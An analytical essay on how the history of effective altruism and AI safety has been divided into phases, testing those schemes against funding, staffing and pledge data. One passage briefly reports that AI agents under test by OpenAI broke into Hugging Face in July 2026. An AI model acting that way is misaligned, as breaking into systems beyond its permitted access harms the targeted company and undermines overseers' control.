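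Funders' categories can cause much larger errors. A commenter on the 2022 tally concluded that FTX had given ten times more to AI than Open Philanthropy, because FTX had granted $20 million so far that year and Open Philanthropy seemed to have granted $1.8 million. The tally's compiler replied that Open Philanthropy sometimes labels a grant as both "longtermism" and "AI", but its downloadable database keeps only one label. The AI total had therefore left out a grant of over $13 million. Including it raises Open Philanthropy's total to about $15 million and lowers the ratio of FTX's grants to Open Philanthropy's from about 11 to about 1.3.

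Annual figures can also mislead because some grants cover several years. Animal charities were on course to receive only about 5 percent of the money in 2022, their smallest share since 2015. But another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had made several large animal welfare grants in 2021 that would last two or three years, so the charities may not have had less to spend. The figures also depend on the funder, since different funders favour different causes. A commenter on *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* remarked that it showed more money going to longtermism and less to global health than other analyses did. Someone who looked only at grants from EA Funds, which lets individual donors give through expert-run funds, would probably date the longtermist wave earlier and think it larger.

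### Did funding fall after FTX?

West gave a shortage of money as one of his two reasons for suspecting that a third wave had begun in 2023. Whether he was right about the shortage depends on whether one counts the money donors had promised, the money charities received, or the number of people giving.

Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) quotes MacAskill's estimate from May 2022 that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. FTX's collapse six months later ended that prospect. The commenter who disputed West's claim left FTX out, and pointed out that several organisations that raise money from the public, including GiveWell, were bringing in more than before.

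GiveWell's own figures partly support both the commenter and West. It raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, and GiveWell (2025) reports $415 million for the year before its post. That is well above the 2020 level, as the commenter would expect, but well below the 2021 peak, which West would have remembered.

Grants for longtermist work depended more on FTX, which supplied about 70 percent of the money in the 2022 tally for the first eight months of that year ($97 million of $139.5 million). The true share was probably lower, because Open Philanthropy announces many of its grants months late. Even so, someone who wanted to start an AI safety project in early 2023 had good reason to feel that funding had dried up.

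In November 2025, *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* claimed that grants had been falling steadily since FTX. A commenter calculated that, after inflation, grants fell from 2022 to 2024 by 9 percent for global health, 13 percent for longtermism, 23 percent for animal welfare and 21 percent for building the movement. But the author had left out several growing funders, and Open Philanthropy's database may have been missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. After adding better data, the author withdrew the claim of a steady decline.

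*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) draws on a survey of a network of more than 60 organisations that direct donations. It puts the 2024 total at about $1.2 billion, up from 2023 mainly because of Founders Pledge and the Navigation Fund. If that grew by half the next year, it would reach the $1.8 billion in Wiblin's summary. So the older funders probably did give less for a while after 2022, but other donors made up for it, and by 2025 the total was rising fast.

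Total funding can rise while parts of the field shrink. One reader of the 2025 update couldn't reconcile steady funding for catastrophic risks other than AI with cutbacks at groups that studied them. ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, had downsized heavily, and CSER in Cambridge had also shrunk.

Participation fell more clearly than funding. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compiled public data from roughly the first ten months after the bankruptcy. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month from December 2022. The number of people giving through EA Funds was higher than a year earlier in every month from the funds' opening in 2017 until December 2022. By September 2023, it was about 20 percent lower than a year earlier. New pledges at Giving What We Can fell by about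 70 percent.

The amounts donated through EA Funds have a less obvious break. The same analysis compares the first nine months of 2023 with the same months of earlier years. With 2020 set at 100, these comparisons imply donations of about 247 in 2021, 138 in 2022 and 106 in 2023. Donors therefore gave about 44 percent less in the first nine months of 2022, before FTX failed, than in the same months of 2021. Cryptocurrencies were falling at the time, and 2021 had been an unusually good year.

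A commenter thought that many of these figures showed a return to normal growth after a boom. The analysis's author disagreed, because so many different measures turned at almost exactly the time of FTX's bankruptcy, whereas Bitcoin had been losing value for a year. The author seems to be right about newsletter subscribers and donor numbers. But 80,000 Hours reported no large effect from FTX on its own figures, so people were still interested in its careers advice. That fits West's account quite well, since he places donating in his first wave and makes changing careers the main call to action of his second.

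The pledge figures fit his account less well. Giving What We Can gained an average of about 380 pledgers a year from 2010 to 2019 and, by its latest count, nearly 900 a year since then. Pledging, the typical activity of the first wave, grew faster after that wave was supposed to have ended. Growth slowed after FTX collapsed, and Giving What We Can estimates that it was about 40 percent lower per year in 2023 and 2024 than from 2020 to 2022. This fall is smaller than 70 percent because the comparison covers longer periods, including years before the boom peaked.

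### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In September 2025, he estimated that there were about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Both estimates are in full-time equivalents. By these figures, the number of technical researchers doubled, but their share of the field fell from 75 to 55 percent because non-technical work grew fivefold. Such a shift would be strong evidence for a political wave.

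His list of organisations makes the fivefold growth doubtful. It includes 489 non-technical staff, 294 of them at organisations founded before 2023. Either these older organisations roughly tripled their staff in three years, or the earlier estimate of 100 missed many people who already worked there. If they already had 294 non-technical staff in 2022, the real growth would be from 294 to 489, or about 66 percent.

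Founding dates don't show that policy work grew faster than research either, since organisations founded in 2023 or later employ roughly two-fifths of the people in each of his lists. But 85 of the 195 people at the newer non-technical organisations work for three government bodies, the European AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. This supports the claim in *A genealogy of AI safety* that governments entered the field around 2023, though it also means much of the growth happened outside the two movements.

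McAleese found most of the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then checked their websites. His readers found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff, against the 10 listed. An academic at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of its 25 people worked on advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. These errors are too small to hide the overall growth, but they could easily create a false break in a particular year or hide a real one.

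McAleese's graphs seem to show technical research taking off around 2020. But he also found that steady growth of 21 percent a year fitted the data, and growth at a constant percentage rate always looks as though it has just taken off. At that rate, a field of 620 people in 2025 would have had about 36 in 2010 and 239 in 2020. It would have added about 200 people in ten years and then about 380 in the next five without any change in its rate of growth. For non-technical staff he saw an acceleration around 2023, but a straight line from 2010 to 2025 also fitted well.

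Publications had grown even faster before the third wave. A comment on McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, cites a study in which the yearly number of new alignment preprints and forum posts rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Forum posts accounted for most of the increase. Measuring the field by its publications would date its expansion to West's second wave.

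### Influence at scale in 2025 and 2026

Ngo's last phase is about influence on national and international events, so money and headcount are only indirect evidence for it. Few Americans had heard of effective altruism even after FTX collapsed. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* cites a survey in which about 99 percent of those who had heard of it didn't mention FTX. By 2025 and 2026 the public was paying much more attention to AI, but the polls on data centres and existential risk suggest that its reasons often differed from those of AI safety advocates.

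Politicians had become much more involved. New York passed the RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models and takes effect in January 2027. In July 2026, employees in the industry signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

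Events like these make Ngo's description more plausible than it was when he gave his talk in 2024. They are weaker evidence for his date, because the date depends on what counts as influence. Governments began setting up institutes and holding summits in 2023, but by October 2026 the United States had hardly begun to impose binding rules on AI companies.

The AI industry was also spending heavily on politics. One network of pro-AI political funds had reported raising $75 million. Coefficient Giving committed more than four times that amount in August 2026, but for research, security and training people rather than election advertisements, so the movement could still be outspent in an election.

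It is much harder to say how much of this the two movements caused. People who live near a planned data centre can worry about noise and electricity bills without having heard of alignment. Public concern also rose after ChatGPT let millions of people use a capable AI system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in would have alarmed politicians even if nobody had written about existential risk.

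But the movements had prepared people to respond. METR, which investigated the attack and published a report in August, appears on McAleese's list of AI safety organisations, with 31 staff. Without such groups, the public might have learned less about what the agents did, and a promise to use outside auditors would mean little if nobody were qualified to do the work. This influence is easy to underestimate because it changes how people respond to an event but has little effect on whether it happens.

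The two explanations also overlap. *Superintelligence* and Open Philanthropy's money both contributed to OpenAI. If AI safety advocates helped create the leading AI companies, some of the progress and some of the incidents also resulted from their influence. Ngo's phrase would then be accurate, though in a sense few of them would welcome, and their influence would have started years before 2022. Nobody has a good estimate of how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without them.

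### West's scenarios after three years

West's three scenarios weren't forecasts, but they are still useful for seeing which of the things that people considered possible in 2023 have happened.

The scenario of politics and civil society has done best, but it is only about half right. AI regulation has become a prominent political issue, but the campaign groups were still small in 2025, when McAleese counted about 20 people at Pause AI and 10 at ControlAI, compared with around 600 doing technical research. The scenario also assumed that the technical problems would be relatively easy, which is hard to believe after an AI company's agents broke into another company during a test.

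The claim of a return to the first wave looks mostly wrong. In 2024, animal welfare, which West made the flagship cause of that return, was among the top-rated causes for the first time. But AI advocates hadn't left, and AI's rating had also risen. Grants for animals had fallen since 2022, according to the commenter's figures, and by 2025 money in general was far from scarce.

There is even less evidence for the "forefront of weirdness" scenario and its turn to subjects such as digital minds. Respondents were slightly more willing in 2024 than in 2022 to believe that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds, but on average they still doubted it. MacAskill's call to work on neglected problems around superintelligence partly resembles this scenario, but he wants effective altruists to stay involved with AI.

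In both scenarios, AI safety left effective altruism once it became mainstream. Instead, the movement's largest funder spent several times more on it. A commenter on a draft of West's post suggested something closer to what happened. AI safety would become a large subject outside effective altruism, most of the work on it would be ineffective, and donors would pay effective altruists and people close to them for the work they considered effective. The same commenter wondered whether the public might come to see AI safety as mainly about copyright, bias and unemployment. In 2026, campaigners were arguing about roughly those issues, but with data centres in place of copyright.

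## Is it a mistake to divide this history into phases at all?

Most of the figures show gradual changes with different dates, which is one reason to doubt that this history has phases. The schemes also put the same well-known events in different places. The table compares four schemes. Where a writer doesn't mention an event, the table places it by its date alone.

| Event | West | Ngo | Burden et al. | Beard and Torres |
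|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | First wave | Mobilisation | End of the second era | Longtermist wave, as the systems wave begins |
| Founding of OpenAI (December 2015) | First wave | Mobilisation | Third era | Longtermist and systems waves |
| The word "longtermism" (October 2017) | Start of the second wave | Mobilisation | Third era | Longtermist and systems waves |
| Collapse of FTX (November 2022) | End of the second wave | Influence at scale | Third era | After the account ends |
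| Pause letter (March 2023) | Start of the third wave | Influence at scale | Third era | After the account ends |

*Superintelligence* has a different place in each of three histories, and all three placements can be right because the writers were interested in different things. West was interested in which cause the movement put first, and in 2014 that was still global health, so the book falls in the middle of his first wave. Burden et al. were interested in how researchers argued. For them the book ends an era because it collected a decade of reasoning about idealised agents. They also think the attention it got, including praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, may have helped cause the growth in research and funding that followed. That is presumably why Ngo, who wanted to know when people began to act on their ideas, lists it under mobilisation.

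### When the schemes contradict each other

Two schemes contradict each other only if they make incompatible claims about the same feature of the same group of people. The claim that global health was effective altruism's flagship cause in 2014 contradicts the claim that existential risk was, but it is compatible with the claim that AI safety researchers mostly reasoned about idealised agents until 2014.

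The longtermist wave is a harder case. Beard and Torres start theirs after 2009, about eight years before West's, and both schemes cover effective altruists. However, Beard and Torres describe the values behind research on existential risk, which only a small part of the movement was doing in 2012. A few researchers could have held longtermist views before the word existed, while most other effective altruists were giving to malaria charities. The two schemes would conflict if West had meant that hardly anyone in the movement held such views before 2017, but he chose that year only because someone coined the word "longtermism" then.

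West and Ngo have a milder disagreement about FTX's collapse. Both count it among the signs of a third wave, and they differ only over which event best marks that wave.

Ngo and Burden et al. may have a more important disagreement about when the field's basic ideas were settled. In Ngo's history, people worked out the big ideas by about 2013 and then built organisations to act on them. Burden et al. describe researchers questioning several of the basic ideas after 2014, including whether an advanced AI system would pursue goals at all. They also say that political and other social scientists joined the field in this period, partly because researchers had realised that not every existential risk from AI would come from a technical error. If Burden et al. are right, people were still working out what the problem was during the years that Ngo assigns to mobilisation. Ngo could answer that by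 then organisation-building mattered more than thinking. He may be right, but he would need to say how he was measuring it.

### Arbitrary boundaries

The simplest objection to phases is that their boundaries are arbitrary. West says so himself, and the figures on money and people don't change suddenly at either Ngo's boundary of 2013 or West's of 2017.

The best reply is that two periods can differ a great deal even if the years on either side of the boundary between them are much alike. Effective altruism had far more money in 2022 than in 2012, and its members talked much more about AI, wherever one draws the line between those years.

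An arbitrary boundary becomes a problem when someone uses it to explain an event. In West's first wave people were asked to donate, and in his second they were asked to change careers. OpenAI, founded in 2015, falls in the first. If West had started the second wave two years earlier, OpenAI would have fallen in the second, which arguably suits a company that was recruiting researchers, though nothing about OpenAI would have been different. A sensible precaution is to move the boundary by a couple of years and check whether the conclusion still holds.

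### Where the first wave never ended

One commenter on West's post, who lived far from the movement's hubs, suggested that West had described the movement's cutting edge, the subjects that produced lively arguments on its discussion site. The commenter wrote that the world "still desperately needs Wave 1". The movement's own home page mostly described work of that kind. The commenter thought most people outside the hubs first came to effective altruism because poverty, disease and famine upset them and they were frustrated at how little existing aid achieved.

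The commenter also thought West had made the first wave too narrow by reducing it to donations. Effective altruists could also try to change how governments spend their aid budgets, for example by persuading them to give people cash instead of spending ten times as much on solving people's problems for them. Careful, quantitative work on poverty may still be neglected, even though poverty itself isn't.

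The usual reply is that a new wave doesn't end the earlier ones. Beard and Torres say this of their waves, and another commenter said it of West's. This works well against the objection that malaria charities still exist, but less well against this commenter, whose experience raises the question of where a wave has to be dominant to count as one. If newcomers in most countries still join because they care about global poverty, longtermism may have dominated conversation in Oxford and San Francisco without dominating the movement. West's second wave would then need a more modest description, such as "what people in the hubs were most excited about".

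### Insiders and their surroundings

People in the hubs may also exaggerate how much has changed. A commenter who had read a draft of West's post thought that effective altruists react too strongly to whatever fills the news or their own social networks for a few weeks, and too slowly to changes in the outside world, such as COVID. People's sense of how much has changed is therefore poor evidence of whether a new phase has begun.

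The commenter dealt with this by giving more weight to changes that are hard to reverse. Public opinion usually changes slowly, so a sudden shift might be a local mood. Governments that had begun to take AI risk seriously seemed somewhat less likely to forget about it. One future the commenter imagined in 2023 was that public attention would pass, leaving a few AI safety projects behind. Three years later, after the attack on Hugging Face and the White House accord, that future looks unlikely. West's impression that AI safety was becoming mainstream has held up well. The 2022 forecast of lasting growth, which FTX's failure made obsolete within months, is a better example of insiders mistaking a temporary change for a new phase.

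The commenter who wanted West's waves to describe either the movement or its surroundings, but not both, made a related complaint. The best reply is that a movement's history has to include both, because its members respond to events. This commenter had seen people starting AI groups, getting funding for them, and doing policy work in a way they hadn't seen before. A historian of a trade union would likewise discuss both recessions and members' morale, but would also say whether a recession lowered morale. West's table doesn't separate causes from effects. Two timelines side by side, one for the movement and one for the world, would make it easier to see which changed first.

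### Advice presented as history

West left most of his third column blank. One reader warned that this format could keep people fixed on the structure of their past strategy. Anyone who fills in the blanks assumes that the next phase will have one main constraint, one call to action and one flagship cause, but different causes might need quite different things.

Several commenters filled the blanks with what they wanted. One hoped the third wave would be less utilitarian and have more art in it, and said they had argued for this in many earlier posts. Another wanted an "institutional turn", with more attention to how institutions make decisions, both in the movement and in society. Someone else hoped for more focus on poorer countries. It's hard to see how studying the first two waves could have led the commenters to these ideas, though all of them may be good.

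The reply to this objection is that advice that comes with a history can still be right, but it needs an argument of its own. A good test is to restate the advice without mentioning any phase. The commenter who wanted more art argued separately that utilitarian habits of work wear people out, and pictured an effective altruist drinking Huel, a meal replacement, alone at a desk. One could investigate this claim about overwork, and calling the present a third wave adds nothing to it.

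MacAskill's 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, places the movement "at a crossroads", which also makes the present sound like the moment for a decision. But he says openly that he is arguing for one course. He wants effective altruists to take on neglected problems such as the welfare and character of AI systems, the concentration of human power, and the governance of space. A reader can judge that list without first agreeing that the movement is at a crossroads. In Ngo's talk, the advice is harder to separate from the phases, because each wave comes with its own skills and ethics. Raemon, the reader who objected that "be virtuous" doesn't tell people what to do, agreed with much of what Ngo said but didn't find that it made a compelling case for Ngo's point.

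### Was existential risk there from the start?

The same few people led effective altruism through several of its supposed waves, but the movement could still have changed, since leaders can change what they do. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and at first recommended only charities whose work was proven and ready to grow. In 2011, still under his leadership, GiveWell started the project that became Open Philanthropy, to look for unproven work that might achieve much more.

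The division into phases would have a more serious problem if the leaders had held the second wave's views all along. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) argues that they had. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists posted online and collected over 12,000 texts. Her analysis uses 4,836 of them, about a quarter from three discussion forums. She also tracked changes to organisations' websites and traced the movement's funding.

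She concludes that the movement always talked to the public and new recruits about ending poverty through effective giving, while talking among committed members about AI, existential risk and other transhumanist concerns, which it later called longtermism. On this account, journalists who asked in 2022 why effective altruists had abandoned bednets for AI had misunderstood the movement from the beginning.

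Much of Gleiberman's evidence is about dates. Toby Ord was working with Nick Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped make Giving What We Can's first logo. In 2006, Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with showing him how to compare charities by their effects on health, was already describing work on existential risk as the most cost-effective way to save lives. Gleiberman also quotes MacAskill, who wrote approvingly in 2012 that newcomers usually began by caring about poverty or animals and that arguments about existential risk often won them over later.

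Gleiberman calls this recruitment a "funnel", which could also explain the distant commenter's experience. People outside the hubs may come for the poverty work because the first wave is still going on, because the movement uses that work to draw people in, or for both reasons.

Other critics of longtermism describe a break where Gleiberman sees continuity. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, calls longtermism an outgrowth of a movement that originally concentrated on poverty and factory farming. IAI's *What we don't owe the future* proposes two waves, the first influenced by Peter Singer, the philosopher who argued that rich people should give much more to the poor, and the second focused on longtermism. Neither is a reply to Gleiberman, but their histories are close to the one she rejects. The choice of history affects the criticism, because a break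 would mean that effective altruism was a decent project that went wrong, while continuity would mean that its public image was misleading from the start.

Gleiberman's case is strong on what the leaders believed, because anyone can check when they wrote something, but weaker on strategy. She notes that around 2010 Nick Beckstead presented himself in the media as focused on global poverty while his own work was about the distant future. But he had just helped to start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose pledge was then explicitly about fighting poverty in developing countries, so it would have been odd for him to talk to reporters about anything else. She also cites many guides on how to present effective altruism to different audiences, and official advice to consult the Centre for Effective Altruism before giving an interview. Many organisations give such advice, though,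 and the leaders did discuss existential risk on public websites; Gleiberman herself calls the agenda "hidden in plain sight".

She didn't interview members because she thought the movement's control over its image would make them less candid. This is a reasonable choice, but it means she can show what people wrote more easily than why they wrote it. She accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good.

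Her argument also depends on whose history is being told. She gave priority to posts by leaders and committed members, and holds that effective altruism is essentially what the people who created it and run its main organisations say it is. Someone who counts ordinary members and donors will find much more change. Suppose that all 20 leaders of a movement cared about existential risk in both 2012 and 2022, while the number of its 1,000 ordinary members who did rose from 200 to 500. Someone who studied only the leaders would miss that change.

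Even Gleiberman's account has a turning point, and it is close to West's boundary. Around 2016 or 2017, she writes, the leaders began to endorse AI safety and existential risk more openly as causes, some members objected, and since 2018 many of the objectors seem to have drifted away. If Gleiberman is right, 2017 marks a change in what the movement admitted to and in who stayed, which is a good reason to describe the second wave differently but not to drop it.

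### What historians of feminism object to

West borrowed the word "waves" from feminism, whose historians have argued about it for years. *No permanent waves* (Hewitt, 2010) collects seventeen essays on women's movements in the United States since the early nineteenth century. Its contributors argue for new chronologies and for a wider view of who took part and what they wanted.

The conventional first wave runs from the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848 to the constitutional amendment of 1920 that guaranteed women the vote. In her own essay, Hewitt reconsiders this as a "master" narrative. A story that ends with the vote makes the vote look like the movement's purpose, and leaves less room for women mainly concerned with slavery, wages or property. In the same book, Becky Thompson recasts the chronology of the second wave around multiracial feminism. If a historian follows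 only white women's best-known organisations, the movement can seem to decline in years when other women were still building theirs.

People also name waves afterwards. Hewitt (2012), in *Feminist Frequencies*, begins with the 1920 presidential election and points out that scholars and activists applied the label "First Wave" later, so the women who voted that November couldn't have thought of themselves as the first of several waves. Her title refers to radio waves. Stations broadcast on many frequencies at once, and one that is faint in one place may be loud in another, whereas an ocean wave has to break before the next can reach the shore.

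Phase labels can make earlier people look simpler than they were. In Women in Theology's *Reframing feminist waves* (2016), a writer who considered herself a third-wave feminist describes studying the WCTU, a women's temperance organisation. She found some of the failings she expected of first-wave feminists, but also a confidence and energy she admired, and wondered if her admiration was a betrayal. Reading Hewitt's book persuaded her that the problem was the history she had absorbed.

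Most of this applies to effective altruism. West's table leaves out animal advocates, including West himself, much as the standard history of feminism leaves out women whose organisations were less famous. His first wave also got its name only after people had started to talk about a second. A newcomer who learns that the first wave was about donations may be surprised that its founders also discussed human extinction, as Gleiberman shows. Radio waves seem a better image than ocean waves for a movement in which people have worked on malaria, chicken welfare and AI at the same time.

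The comparison has limits. American feminism is nearly two centuries old and has involved millions of women, and decades separate its conventional first and second waves. Effective altruism is less than twenty years old, and many people have been through all its phases. It is also more centralised. According to Gleiberman, the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the main forum, organises the main conferences and supports hundreds of local groups. A change of mind among a few people at the centre could therefore spread quickly, which makes movement-wide phases somewhat more plausible in effective altruism than in feminism.

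### A theory with a mechanism

Waves describe a sequence without explaining it. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, try to explain why some groups succeed in promoting a research programme or a way of thinking that other scientists or intellectuals resist. They propose that such a movement is more likely to arise or succeed when:

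1. respected people in a field are dissatisfied with its dominant ideas;
2. the movement has access to resources such as jobs, money and prestige;
3. its members have places where they can regularly meet potential recruits;
4. they present their ideas in a way that appeals to the people they want to convince.

AI safety acquired these advantages at different times. LessWrong gave it a meeting place in 2009, when the movement had little money and its best-known writer, Yudkowsky, had no academic position. Bostrom's post at Oxford supplied some prestige. Open Philanthropy brought much more money after 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented the worries in terms that machine-learning researchers already used. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in their field, later added their support. On this account, the movement could speed up several times without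 one decisive turning point.

The theory also helps explain why an event can hurt one part of a movement and spare another. FTX's collapse hurt groups that had counted on its grants, but it gave machine-learning researchers no new reason to be satisfied with their field. The Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had plenty of donors, but its university faculty stopped it from hiring, and the money couldn't make up for that.

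The four conditions are fairly loose and easy to find in any movement once it has succeeded. A better test would be to look for movements that had the same advantages and failed. The theory also suits alignment research better than effective altruism as a whole, because people who donate bednets aren't trying to change an academic field. And it doesn't entirely eliminate phases, since Frickel and Gross treat movements as episodes that end when the movement either disappears or becomes an ordinary part of intellectual life.

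### The use of a rough scheme

The commenter who wanted to split West's second wave in two gave two reasons for having waves at all. The first was that they help newcomers and outsiders make sense of material from different years. In 2011, for example, 80,000 Hours encouraged students to consider "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. By 2023, according to Gleiberman, it no longer advocated this and recommended careers in areas such as AI safety and biosecurity. Someone who reads both pieces of advice may think that one must be a mistake. The publication dates would show which was newer, but West's table also suggests that the advice changed because the movement had been short of money and was later short of people.

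The commenter's second reason was that waves help people state their position. Someone who says "I'm a first-wave EA" can convey in a few words that they care most about global health, like strong evidence and see donating as the main way to help. The listener still has to check, because some people who joined in 2010 cared more about animals or AI, but the speaker can correct any wrong guesses.

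Another commenter thought that effective altruists badly needed simple summaries of their history and current beliefs. The movement passes on its knowledge mostly through blog posts, and nobody can read them all, so people keep writing posts that cover the same ground. The commenter compared this to making every mapmaker redraw the whole sea for a map of one town. A rough scheme that most people accept would let them spend more time on what they disagree about. The commenter disagreed with part of West's scheme, thinking that the push for longtermism had been too short to define the whole second wave, and the table made that disagreement easy to state.

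The commenter who disputed West's figures on money still found the waves useful, because they captured "the prevailing narrative". This is a more limited defence, but a good one. In June 2023 many effective altruists believed they had become much poorer, and they made decisions about jobs and grants on that basis. To understand those decisions, a historian needs to know about that belief as well as how much money they actually had.
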